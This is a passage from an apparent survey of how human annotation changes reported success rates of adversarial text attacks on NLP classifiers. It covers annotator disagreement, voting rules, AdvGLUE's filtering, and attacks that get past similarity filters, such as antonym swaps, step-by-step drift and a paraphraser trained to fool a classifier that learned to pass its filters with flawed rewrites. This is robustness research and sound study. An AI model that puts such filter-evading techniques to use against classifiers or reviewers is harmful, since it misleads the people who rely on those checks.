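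Wang and colleagues describe kappa values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. Researchers can't tell from a low kappa which of the causes is responsible. Discarding every text with a split vote can produce a high kappa even if the annotators are no more careful than before.

### Texts without a single right answer

If disagreement were only noise, collecting more votes would reveal the right label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with about 500 entailment pairs and 50 raters per pair. Raters used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski checked whether the ratings for each pair clustered around one value or several, and tested the result on ratings they had held back.

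For most pairs, the ratings formed a single cluster, but about 20% of pairs had a substantial second one. In one case, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. The average of their answers would fall between the two clusters, at a value few raters had chosen.

Giving raters more context didn't reduce disagreement either. In a smaller experiment, the spread of ratings grew when raters saw whole sentences instead of single words, and again when they saw a paragraph. Longer texts take more effort to read, which may explain part of the increase.

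ChaosNLI shows two ways a gold label can mislead. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, so the gold label was a poor estimate of what most people think. In another pair, the premise describes someone gliding under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new votes split 50–50 between entailment and neutral, so neither label can be the one correct answer.

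The new majority differed from the old one in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so these rates don't apply to SNLI and MNLI as a whole. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full development sets from which the pairs came. Even 100 votes didn't always settle the label, because when a separate group of 100 people labelled a sample of the pairs, their majority matched the first group's for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs.

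Annotator disagreement matters for attacks on borderline originals. If the victim model labels the parachute pair "entailment" and a harmless rewording changes the label to "neutral", the attack counts as a success. The model was inconsistent, but half of all readers would have labeled the original "neutral" too.

Some of the disagreement is still error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. In one pair, the premise was that preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The last two later rejected their own explanations, which left only the neutral label.

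Annotators withdrew all support for at least one of their labels in 37.6% of the pairs. But the average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the variation in place. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a similar result for data in which people choose the better of two AI responses. Annotation error accounted for less than a quarter of the disagreements.

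### How many votes should a rewrite need?

Researchers who want one verdict per rewrite need a voting rule, and the rule affects the validity rate even when the annotators and texts stay the same. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from any of the studies. It assumes two possible labels and five annotators who make mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, the chance that at least four choose the correct label is

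**p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)**

For p = 0.85, this is 0.444 + 0.392, or about 84%. A simple majority rule also accepts three-to-two votes, which adds 10p³(1 − p)² and brings the total to about 97%.

| Annotator accuracy | Rewrite | Accepted with at least 4 votes | Accepted with at least 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Keeps its label | 84% | 97% |
| 85% | Has the opposite label | 0.2% | 3% |
| 70% | Keeps its label | 53% | 84% |
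| 70% | Has the opposite label | 3% | 16% |
| – | Has no clear label, so votes are random | 19% | 50% |

The four-vote rule, which Wang and colleagues used for *Adversarial GLUE*, excludes nearly all rewrites with the wrong label. But it also rejects about one in six valid rewrites when annotators are 85% accurate, and almost half when they are 70% accurate. This loss is acceptable in a benchmark, where reliable labels matter more than keeping every valid example. In an estimate of an attack's success rate, however, it makes the attack look weaker than it is. A simple majority loses few valid rewrites but accepts half of the rewrites that have no clear label.

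The 85% figure matches the score that Wang and colleagues required on 20 practice examples. Passing that test doesn't guarantee 85% accuracy on later work, because an annotator who is right only 70% of the time would still get 17 or more of the 20 right about once in nine attempts.

Real annotators also don't make mistakes independently, because a confusing text confuses many of them at once. Suppose that every annotator is right on half of the texts and 70% accurate on the other half. Average accuracy is still 85%, but the four-vote rule now accepts only 76% of valid rewrites, and a simple majority accepts 92%.

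Requiring unanimity is stricter still. For the Tibetan benchmark in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept a rewrite only if all three annotators scored it 4 or 5 out of 5. If each annotator independently scored 85% of acceptable rewrites that high, this rule would keep 61% of them.

### Adjusting for ordinary disagreement

Researchers can estimate how much disagreement an attack caused by also having people label the original texts. In the 378-reader study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the gold label to 88.78% of originals and 71.86% of attacked texts. The study's introduction describes the remaining 28.14% of attacked texts as texts that people would put in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the gold label on 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks may not account for all of that 28.14%.

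Dyrmishi and colleagues don't make the following adjustment. Let a be readers' accuracy, m their agreement with the gold label on attacked texts, and r the share of attacked texts whose true label has flipped. Readers give the old label when they correctly read an unflipped text or misread a flipped one:

**m = (1 − r)a + r(1 − a)**

Solving for r gives

**r = (a − m) ÷ (2a − 1) = (0.8878 − 0.7186) ÷ 0.7756 ≈ 0.22**

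Under these assumptions, about 22% of the labels truly flipped, not 28%. Subtracting one agreement rate from the other gives 17%, which is too low because some readers misread flipped texts and choose the old label.

The main assumption is that readers are equally accurate on original and attacked texts. Attacked texts are often clumsy, so readers may misread them more. If accuracy on attacked texts were 80% instead of 88.78%, the estimate would fall to about 14%.

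The formula also assumes that every attacked text is either positive or negative. Readers had to choose one, so a text with no clear sentiment would get the old label about half the time. The same figures would result if no labels had flipped but about 44% of the attacked texts had become ambiguous, or if some labels had flipped and some other texts had become ambiguous. These cases can't be distinguished with the adjustment, which is a good reason to offer a "cannot tell" option.

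Finally, the originals have to be a fair comparison. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers labelled originals that were unrelated to the attacked texts. An attack starts only from texts that the victim model classified correctly, and these may be clearer than average. If so, readers' accuracy on the true starting texts would be above 88.78%, and the estimated share of flipped labels would rise.

### How the question affects the answer

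*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists task design as a cause of disagreement, alongside the text and the annotator. It also cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Screen layout can also affect labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language, using the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, while those who answered the hate speech question for all their tweets before the offensive language question marked 33.5%. If a study used different layouts for originals and rewrites, researchers could mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the attack.

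Studies of adversarial text mostly ask one of three questions, and each can bias the verdict in its own way.

Having annotators label only the rewrite comes closest to the victim model's own task and prevents the original from influencing their answers. But wrong gold labels and annotators' ordinary mistakes then count against the attack. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reduced the problem of wrong gold labels by having two judges label a shuffled mixture of originals and rewrites. It then compared the human label for each rewrite with the human label for its original, rather than with the gold label. However, a judge who remembers one version may give the other the same label.

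Rating scales replace the forced choice but require a cut-off. In *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, five workers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts from 1 to 5. A sentiment label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3, so a median of exactly 3 did not count. The result also depends on how researchers combine the ratings. If workers rate a rewritten positive review 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, its label is preserved according to the median (4) but not the mean (2.8).

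**Asking annotators whether the rewrite has the same label as the original** avoids the problem of wrong gold labels, but seeing the original can influence how they read the rewrite. Suppose an attack shortens the review "The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through" to "The plot is thin. I laughed all the way through." On its own, the new version could be mocking the film, but next to the original it reads as praise. Kern and colleagues warn of a similar effect, anchoring, when annotators review labels suggested by a program. Seeing both versions can also make annotators too strict, because it draws their attention to small changes in tone that wouldn't affect the label.

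Similarity ratings are biased towards shared wording, as Morris and colleagues warned, which puts paraphrases at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues' scale, for example, gives the lowest score to a rewrite that significantly alters either "the appearance or semantics" of the original. That suits attacks that swap similar-looking Tibetan syllables, but almost any good paraphrase would get the lowest score.

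Annotators also differ in how they use the top of a similarity scale. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) dealt with this by including pairs of identical texts. The average score for these pairs shows how annotators rate an unchanged text, which is a fairer standard than the scale's maximum.

### What to do with ambiguous rewrites

If 100 rewrites fool the victim model, annotators might agree that 60 kept the original label and 15 reversed it, but fail to agree on a label for the other 25. The share of valid rewrites is then 60% if the researchers count the ambiguous ones as failures, or 80% (60 out of 75) if they drop them.

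Counting ambiguous rewrites as failed attacks makes sense when the original was clear, because the attack was supposed to keep the correct answer and the rewrite no longer has one. *Geometry-Inspired Attack* took this approach with news articles, counting any text without a majority label as misclassified. The number of ambiguous rewrites is worth reporting separately, since it can be large. Wang and colleagues rejected more examples for low agreement than for a changed majority label.

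Dropping ambiguous rewrites is reasonable when building a benchmark, because answers can't be scored if the question has no agreed answer. But when estimating how often an attack produces valid text, dropping them leaves one of the attack's main faults uncounted.

When an original example is ambiguous, the attack didn't cause the problem, so researchers can fairly exclude it, provided that they do so before the attack and remove it from the total as well as from the successes. This can remove many examples. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) collected five new labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral. All five annotators agreed on 105 pairs, and four agreed on another 68. The remaining 52, or 23%, would have failed a rule requiring four matching votes before any attack. The rate may differ for other entailment pairs, because the researchers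 chose many of these pairs for having labels that changed when a picture replaced the first sentence.

Annotators' confidence and a sentence's grammar are both weak guides to which originals are ambiguous. In Riedler and colleagues' study, confidence averaged 5.39 out of 6 on pairs where annotators were unanimous and 4.67 on pairs where they split three to two. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reports that features such as negation and words like "every" and "most" explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across ChaosNLI. ChaosNLI contains mostly contested pairs, so these features might be more useful in a broader sample.

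A third option is to keep the ambiguous texts and score the model against the distribution of human labels. In a simple version, the model's score on each text is the share of annotators who chose the same label. If annotators split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral" on a rewritten entailment pair, a model that answers "neutral" gets half credit, and one that answers "contradiction" gets none. No annotator chose "contradiction", so that answer is a real error, which both other approaches would discard.

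Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, as well as Nie and colleagues, want models to predict the whole distribution of human answers. Attack studies would need far more annotation to do this, because when annotators are evenly divided, the estimated split has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points with five votes and about 10 with 100.

It also requires a baseline, because models may match human disagreement poorly even on unaltered text. Nie and colleagues tested nine models on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, and on their main measure none came closer to the human distribution than a guess that gave every label equal probability. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, but Riedler and colleagues found that the uncertainty of 13 newer models, which process both text and images, also tracked human uncertainty only weakly. A poor match on a rewritten text is therefore evidence against the model's robustness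 only if the match was better on the original.

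## Why do invalid rewrites collect among the successes?

In the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, 58% of people's successful rewrites kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of their unsuccessful ones. Selection can produce such a gap because an attack keeps the rewrites that change the victim model's prediction, and a good model changes its prediction when the true label changes. A rewrite that changes the true label is therefore more likely to count as a success than one that preserves it.

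### How selection works

The size of the effect depends on three quantities. In this calculation, the task has two labels and a rewrite is valid if it keeps the gold label.

- v is the share of all rewrites that keep the label.
- a is the chance that the victim model gets one of these wrong.
- b is the chance that the prediction changes when the true label has changed.

A share va of all rewrites keep the label and fool the model. Another share, (1 − v)b, lose the label and change the prediction. The raw success rate is the sum of the two, so

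**valid share of successes = va ÷ (va + (1 − v)b)**

For example, if v = 0.9, a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, then 900 of 1,000 rewrites are valid. The model gets 90 of these wrong, and its prediction changes on 80 of the 100 invalid ones. That makes 170 successes, of which 90, or 53%, are valid, compared with 90% of all the rewrites.

Now suppose a better classifier faces the same rewrites, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.95.

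| Illustration, 1,000 rewrites | Weaker classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rewrites that fool the model | 90 | 18 |
| Invalid rewrites that change the prediction | 80 | 95 |
| Raw success rate | 17% | 11.3% |
| Rate of true failures | 9% | 1.8% |
| Valid share of successes | 53% | 16% |

The better classifier makes 80% fewer real errors, but the raw attack success rate against it is only a third lower. Even against a perfect classifier, with a = 0 and b = 1, the raw success rate would be 10%, and every counted success would be a correct answer by the classifier.

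Invalid rewrites collect among the successes whenever b is larger than a. The figures from Mozes and colleagues give rough values for both. People succeeded in 48.8% of their attacks, so about 74% of their rewrites kept the sentiment. The prediction changed on about 38% of the rewrites that kept the sentiment and on about 80% of the rest. These estimates leave out rewrites with no clear sentiment and describe the final versions that people submitted after several tries.

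A high b is desirable in a classifier because, with two labels, b is the model's accuracy on texts whose label has changed. Some defences may reduce it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that image classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely to miss changes that altered the true label. If a text classifier had a = 0.02 but b = 0.3, its raw success rate in the illustration would be only 4.8%. It would look more robust than the better classifier, whose rate is 11.3%, but it would misclassify 70 of the 100 invalid rewrites.

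### The same rewrites against two classifiers

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang et al., 2026) tested the same set of rewrites on two fact-checking classifiers. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, each rewrote 400 false claims from FEVER in five styles, without feedback from the classifiers. The classifier built on BERT correctly rejected 331 of the original claims, and the one built on Gemma-7B, a larger language model, rejected 375.

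A rewrite was valid if it still made the original false claim. One original claim was "Danger UXB is a desk", while the evidence described a television series. GPT-4.1 was told to weaken or remove facts, and it rewrote the claim as "Danger UXB is a television series". This version matches the evidence, so a classifier is right to stop rejecting it.

An automatic check decided which rewrites were valid, and it agreed with human verdicts on 87.5% of a sample of 400. The published counts give these totals:

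| | BERT | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites of claims the model had rejected | 3,310 | 3,750 |
| Changed the prediction | 1,325 (40.0%) | 1,319 (35.2%) |
| Changed the prediction and kept the claim | 462 (14.0%) | 180 (4.8%) |
| Valid share of successes | 35% | 14% |

The Gemma model's raw success rate is about an eighth lower than the BERT model's, but its rate of valid successes is about two thirds lower. The automatic check accepted 52.5% of the sampled rewrites. If that share holds for all rewrites, a is about 27% and b about 55% for the BERT model, while a is about 9% and b about 64% for the Gemma model. The Gemma model, which is the stronger of the two, does better on both, as in the illustration.

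Raw success rates can even make the less vulnerable model look more vulnerable. GPT-4.1's conversational rewrites changed the BERT model's prediction on 12.7% of claims and the Gemma model's on 17.1%. When only valid rewrites are counted, the rates were 10.3% for BERT and 2.4% for Gemma.

Some of the invalid successes come from the instruction to weaken or remove facts, which nearly amounts to a request for invalid rewrites. Without that style, the valid share of successes rises to 42% for the BERT model and 20% for the Gemma model, but the gap remains.

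Cen and colleagues also tested whether the change in meaning caused these successes. They took 40 invalid successes, 20 for each victim model, and had GPT-4.1 restore the original meaning with as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed the validity check, but only 9 still fooled the model, 7 for BERT and 2 for Gemma. The repairs also changed the wording, which may have been enough to undo some attacks, but most of these successes seem to have depended on the change in meaning.

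### What happens when an attack tries many rewrites?

An attack that tries more rewrites is more likely to produce an invalid one. If each rewrite independently has a 90% chance of keeping the label, the chance that at least one of ten is invalid is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 48 rewrites, it is over 99%.

An original counts as broken if any of its rewrites changes the prediction, so trying more rewrites per original raises the success rate. The next table extends the earlier illustration from one rewrite per original to ten.

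| Illustration | Weaker classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite: prediction changes | 17% | 11.3% |
| One rewrite: valid success | 9% | 1.8% |
| Ten rewrites: prediction changes at least once | 84% | 70% |
| Ten rewrites: at least one valid success | 61% | 17% |

More rewrites uncover more real errors. But for the better classifier, the reported success rate would be 70% when only 17% of the originals have a valid rewrite that fools the model. Choosing the rewrite that most reduces the model's confidence in the original label, instead of the first that works, could make this worse, because a rewrite that clearly reverses the true label should produce a confident new prediction.

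Real rewrites are not independent. Ten paraphrases of one sentence may all drop the same clause, which concentrates the invalid ones in fewer originals. In the extreme case, each original's rewrites would be either all valid or all invalid, and only 10% of originals would get an invalid one, rather than 65%.

A rewrite is also more likely to be invalid the more words it replaces. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers individual replacements from word-level attacks, with some surrounding text, and asked whether each preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements received an average rating of at least "somewhat agree". If a rewrite is valid only when every replacement is, a rewrite with i replacements is valid with probability 0.24ⁱ, which is 5.8% for two replacements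 and 1.4% for three. Allowing for how many words the attack usually changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserved the meaning.

That estimate may be too low, because good replacements probably cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms. If every replacement worked in 24% of texts and none worked in the rest, 24% of the rewrites would be valid however many words the attack changed. Hauser and colleagues instead expect the estimate to be too high, because readers become less willing to accept a text as more words change. Requiring every replacement to work is also much stricter than requiring the text to keep its label. In the 378-reader study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the gold label to 86% of TextFooler's texts.

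### A paraphraser trained to fool a classifier

So far, v has been fixed, but an attack that learns from the victim model can lower it by producing more of the invalid rewrites that succeed. The paraphraser that Roth and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning is an example.

The reward for each rewrite depended on how far the victim model's confidence in the original label fell:

**reward = the smaller of 10 and 35 × (fall in confidence)**

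A fall of 29 percentage points was enough for the full reward. To earn any reward, a rewrite also had to pass five automatic filters:

- An entailment model had to put the probability that the rewrite contradicted the original below 20%.
- A similarity score had to be at least 0.8.
- A language model had to judge the sentence more likely than not to be acceptable English.
- The rewrite's length had to be within 30 characters of the original's.
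- The rewrite could not begin or end with a contrast phrase such as "however", unless the original did.

A separate penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original way of paraphrasing.

Only the first filter was meant to protect the label directly. Roth and colleagues added the last two because early versions of the model had learned to pass the others with flawed rewrites. Some rewrites contradicted the original, as when the model removed "fails to" from the review of *Safe Conduct*. The model also truncated text, reducing the same review to "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned" and so losing the criticism. It also put "although" at the start and "nonetheless" at the end, which softened the verdict. Some of its other changes, such as inserting telephone numbers, left the opinion intact but would look odd to any reader.

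The published examples suggest that the final filters did not stop the softening. For a review that complained of unlikable characters, several of the trained model's candidates added "but there is something" at the end. The model evidently learned this ending despite the rule against contrast phrases.

In financial news, the model could also change the label by presenting the same event as good news. The dataset, Financial PhraseBank, labels each sentence positive, neutral or negative for an investor. One negative original said that a company "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs", and the trained model produced the candidate "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs". An investor could reasonably call that positive. Yet it doesn't contradict the original, since the company still cuts ten jobs, so a filter for contradictions could easily accept it. Roth and colleagues noticed that the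 same phrases turned up in rewrites of many different sentences, as the model had learned which wording shifts sentiment in general.

Other successful rewrites look harmless. One replaced "decreased to" with "were limited to" in a statement that net sales had fallen to €49.8 million from €59.9 million. The victim model changed its answer from negative to neutral, although the figures still show the fall.

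### What the blind check found

In the study by Roth and colleagues, three co-authors judged whether rewrites of 41 originals from Financial PhraseBank had kept the original label. The rewrites came from the trained paraphraser, the same model before training, and the strongest word-level attack tested. That attack can replace, add and delete words, and its rewrites had to pass the same five filters.

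The success rates depend on the decoding method, which is how the model picks its 48 candidates. The table uses the rates for low-diversity beam search, which encourages some variety among the candidates, because the checked examples from the trained model came from that method. The last column is the product of the first two and is only a rough correction.

| Attack | Raw success rate | Kept the label | Roughly corrected rate |
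|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained paraphraser | 13.2% | 100% | 13% |
| Trained paraphraser | 79.3–79.9% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongest word-level attack | 91.2% | 50% | 46% |

Training multiplied the raw success rate by about six and the corrected rate by about three and a half. Roth and colleagues give a ratio of about eight, but they measured it with plain beam search, and the checked examples came from a different decoding method. The correction also removes the word-level attack's lead of about 11 points over the trained paraphraser.

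The untrained paraphraser's successes went through selection too, yet all of those checked kept their label. Selection barely inflates the success rate when almost all the available rewrites are valid. Training changed which rewrites were available, and by the rough correction, about half of the successes it added had lost their label.

The sample is too small to support precise figures. The untrained model produced successful attacks for only 18 of the 41 originals, so its 100% is based on those 18. If each original counts once, a model that kept the label 85% of the time would still score 100% on 18 originals about once in 20 tries. An ordinary paraphrase was also enough to fool the classifier on these 18 sentences, so they may have been easier to attack without changing the label. The 9-point difference between the trained paraphraser and the word-level attack could easily be due to chance.

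The sampling adds another uncertainty. The paraphrasers often produced dozens of successful rewrites of one original, so Roth and colleagues grouped similar ones and drew a few from each group, usually 6 to 12 per original. This gives unusual rewrites more weight than they have in the full output, so the 59% is the share of valid rewrites in the sample, not among all successful rewrites.

Multiplying the two percentages also treats the attacks differently. The word-level attack returned one rewrite per original, so if that rewrite was invalid, the original had no valid success. The trained paraphraser usually returned many, so an original with several invalid rewrites may also have had a valid one. The share of originals with at least one valid success is somewhere between about 47% and 80% for the trained paraphraser.

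### Fooling the filter as well as the classifier

An attack with a similarity filter accepts a rewrite x′ of an original x if it meets two conditions:

**f(x′) ≠ f(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε**

Here f is the victim model's prediction, S is the similarity score and ε is the lowest score allowed. An accepted rewrite may keep the original meaning, in which case the victim model has misclassified it, or change the meaning, in which case the similarity filter should have rejected it. The search cannot distinguish these cases, so it accepts both.

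Morris calls the first kind a first-order adversarial example. A second-order adversarial example is a rewrite that fools the filter, whether or not it also fools the victim model. The entailment rewrite that turned two men sitting down into two women standing had a similarity score of 0.93 out of 1.

To see how easily a search can find such cases, Morris attacked the filters directly. The attack replaced at least three words with their antonyms, which should change the meaning, and searched for versions that still scored above the filter's threshold. In one film review, "please those who love movies" became "displease those who hate movies", and the "young" science fiction fans became "old", but the similarity score was still 0.92. An ordinary synonym attack that changed the classifier's prediction on the same review scored 0.96. Only a threshold between the two scores would accept the synonyms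 and reject the antonyms.

Morris tested two filters on 100 texts from each of three datasets, two of film reviews and one of entailment pairs. The Universal Sentence Encoder turns each whole sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. BERTScore compares the sentences word by word. Morris varied each filter's threshold and scored, from 0 to 1, how many synonym attacks it let through before it let through many antonym attacks. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored higher in all nine comparisons, with scores between 0.38 and 0.73, while BERTScore's were between 0.29 and 0.59.

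The filters ranked differently when nobody was attacking them. BERTScore was slightly better than the Universal Sentence Encoder at separating paraphrases from non-paraphrases on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. It also did better on entailment sentences with some words already swapped for synonyms or antonyms. Morris suggests that BERTScore copes better when one or two words have changed, and the Universal Sentence Encoder when more have. Good results on a fixed set of sentence pairs therefore did not guarantee that a filter would hold up against an attack that searches for rewrites that pass it.

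At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and Morris concludes from this that most reported adversarial examples may be first-order. The evidence is weak because the two rates come from separate attacks. The antonym attack had to change three words, while an ordinary attack can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one. Nobody checked the synonym attack's results by hand, so some of those may also have been second-order.

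A search can also get past a filter in small steps. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compared each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so every step could pass the similarity threshold while the text drifted further from the original. When they kept the thresholds but compared every version with the original, the success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Most of the reported success on news articles had therefore depended on this drift, and the remaining successes were not necessarily valid.

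Even a fairly good filter leaves many invalid rewrites among the successes. Suppose a filter rejects 80% of invalid rewrites and 10% of valid ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. In the first illustration, the valid share of successes would rise from 53% to 84% for the weaker classifier and from 16% to 46% for the better one.

Trying more rewrites does not improve that share. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied the same problem in programming, where a language model writes solutions until one passes a set of tests. If wrong programs sometimes pass, more attempts cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

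But a long search does not always destroy the meaning. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko's attack generated eight versions of a research abstract in each of 32 rounds, using the review scores from one round to guide the next. Human raters still found that the attack's filtered rewrites kept the meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases did.

One likely reason is that the attack had many valid ways to succeed. The language models that scored the papers often gave an abstract a higher score when it was reworded without changing its meaning, which means a was high. The raters' three-point scale was also coarse, so an abstract that slightly exaggerated the findings could still have received full marks.

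## How far do success rates fall after human checking?

Some published corrections have cut attack success rates from over 90% to under 10%, but human judgment accounts for only part of that drop. Researchers also discarded examples automatically, estimated validity from single words, or tightened the attack's own filters. Most of the evidence concerns word-level attacks, with the main exception being the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), which also covers sentence-level ones.

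### AdvGLUE's curated success rate

Wang and colleagues used five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), textual entailment (MNLI and RTE), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). They ran five word-level and three sentence-level attacks against BERT, its later variant RoBERTa, and a combination of several RoBERTa models. To build a benchmark with reliable labels, they filtered the successful examples, first automatically and then with human reviewers.

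The curated success rate counts only examples that passed every stage. If C is the set of those examples, then

**curated success rate = (number of originals with f(x) = y, f(A(x)) ≠ y and A(x) in C) ÷ (number of originals with f(x) = y)**

**filter rate = 1 − (curated success rate ÷ attack success rate)**

On MNLI, for example, SCPN's success rate fell from 87.73% to 6.75%, so its filter rate is 1 − 6.75/87.73, or about 92%. The table gives results, averaged over the three victim models, for the two more successful sentence-level attacks, along with Fleiss' kappa before and after curation. T3 alters the original sentence here, whereas in the review experiment described earlier it added a new one.

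| Task | Attack | Success rate | Curated success rate | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SCPN | 65.37% | 6.88% | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | T3 | 97.69% | 10.45% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| MNLI | SCPN | 87.73% | 6.75% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| MNLI | T3 | 91.23% | 3.41% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| RTE | SCPN | 88.45% | 8.30% | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| RTE | T3 | 92.39% | 7.05% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| QNLI | SCPN | 67.37% | 3.90% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
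| QNLI | T3 | 96.41% | 7.59% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| QQP | SCPN | 44.37% | 1.50% | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| QQP | T3 | 48.20% | 1.47% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

T3's 10.45% on film reviews is the highest curated rate of any attack on any task. The third sentence-level attack, AdvFever, applies fixed rules meant to preserve meaning. It changed the prediction for fewer than 7% of originals on every task, even before filtering.

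Careless workers don't fully explain the low kappas before curation. One hundred people tried each task, and between 33 (MNLI) and 70 (SST-2) passed the training. Those who passed then labelled 100 more ordinary examples per task, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.74. On the adversarial examples, the average kappa for each task was between 0.11 and 0.38.

Curation raised these averages to between 0.44 and 0.67. Much of that rise was inevitable, because an example needed four matching votes out of five to be kept. Kappa fell only for T3 on QQP, to 0.10, although a randomly chosen annotator still matched the majority 89% of the time. This is probably because nearly all of the remaining question pairs had the same label.

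### What happened to one hundred successes?

*Adversarial GLUE* reports in its abstract that around 90% of the adversarial examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Programs removed most of the examples before anyone read them, so the 90% is not the share that people rejected.

The first automatic stage, transferability, kept an example that fooled one of the three models only if it also fooled the other two. The second stage, fidelity, removed word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. For sentence-level attacks, it kept the examples with the highest BERTScore similarity to the original. Five annotators then judged each remaining example. An example was rejected if fewer than four of them agreed on a label, or if the label they agreed on differed from the original.

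According to Wang and colleagues, the automatic stages removed about 60–80% of the examples. Of the rest, about 30–40% failed for low agreement and 20–30% for a changed label. Their appendix has a breakdown for the five word-level attacks only. Averaged over those attacks, this is what happened to every 100 successes:

| Outcome | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 61.5 | 41.4 | 56.0 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
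| Failed the fidelity check | 16.0 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.0 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Annotators agreed on another label | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Survived | 10.4 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

On SST-2, the automatic stages removed about 78 of the 100 successes before annotators saw them. Annotators rejected 12 of the remaining 22, only 4 of them because the label had clearly changed. On the other tasks, the automatic stages removed between 77 and 85, so the paper's stated "60–80%" is slightly too low.

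People therefore rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples they saw, depending on the task. That rate is still high, but part of it comes from the strict voting rule. Individual workers correctly labeled 80.4% of ordinary MNLI examples. The voting-rule calculation given earlier implies that workers with that accuracy would reject about a quarter of valid rewrites.

The transferability stage discards rewrites that fool BERT but not a second model, even when the rewording is harmless and BERT's error is real. A rewrite that reverses the true label is likely to pass, because it should change the prediction of any good model. This stage may therefore have raised the share of invalid examples among those that people saw. The limit on changed words probably had the opposite effect. Since nobody labelled the discarded examples, the share of all successes that were valid is unknown.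 For SST-2, it could be anywhere from about 10% to 88%.

Attacks with similar filter rates can also differ widely in how often people accept their output. On SST-2 the filter rate was 90.0% for TextBugger, which misspells words, and 90.6% for TextFooler, which replaces them with synonyms. About 13 of every 100 TextBugger successes reached the annotators, who accepted 10. For TextFooler, about 25 of every 100 reached them, and they accepted 9. People thus accepted 78% of the misspelled reviews they saw and 37% of those with synonyms. Readers can usually work out the intended word from a misspelling, but they can't recover it from a wrong synonym.

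There is no such breakdown for SCPN and T3. The full procedure lowered SCPN's success rate on film reviews from 65.37% to 6.88%, but it is impossible to tell how much of that fall was due to people's verdicts.

### Checking an attack's output afterwards

A simpler approach is to run an attack, show people a sample of its successes, and reduce the success rate by the share they reject. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov did this for TextFooler in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They attacked RoBERTa classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of four collections. Five annotators, all native speakers or highly proficient in English, then judged 100 successful attacks from each collection.

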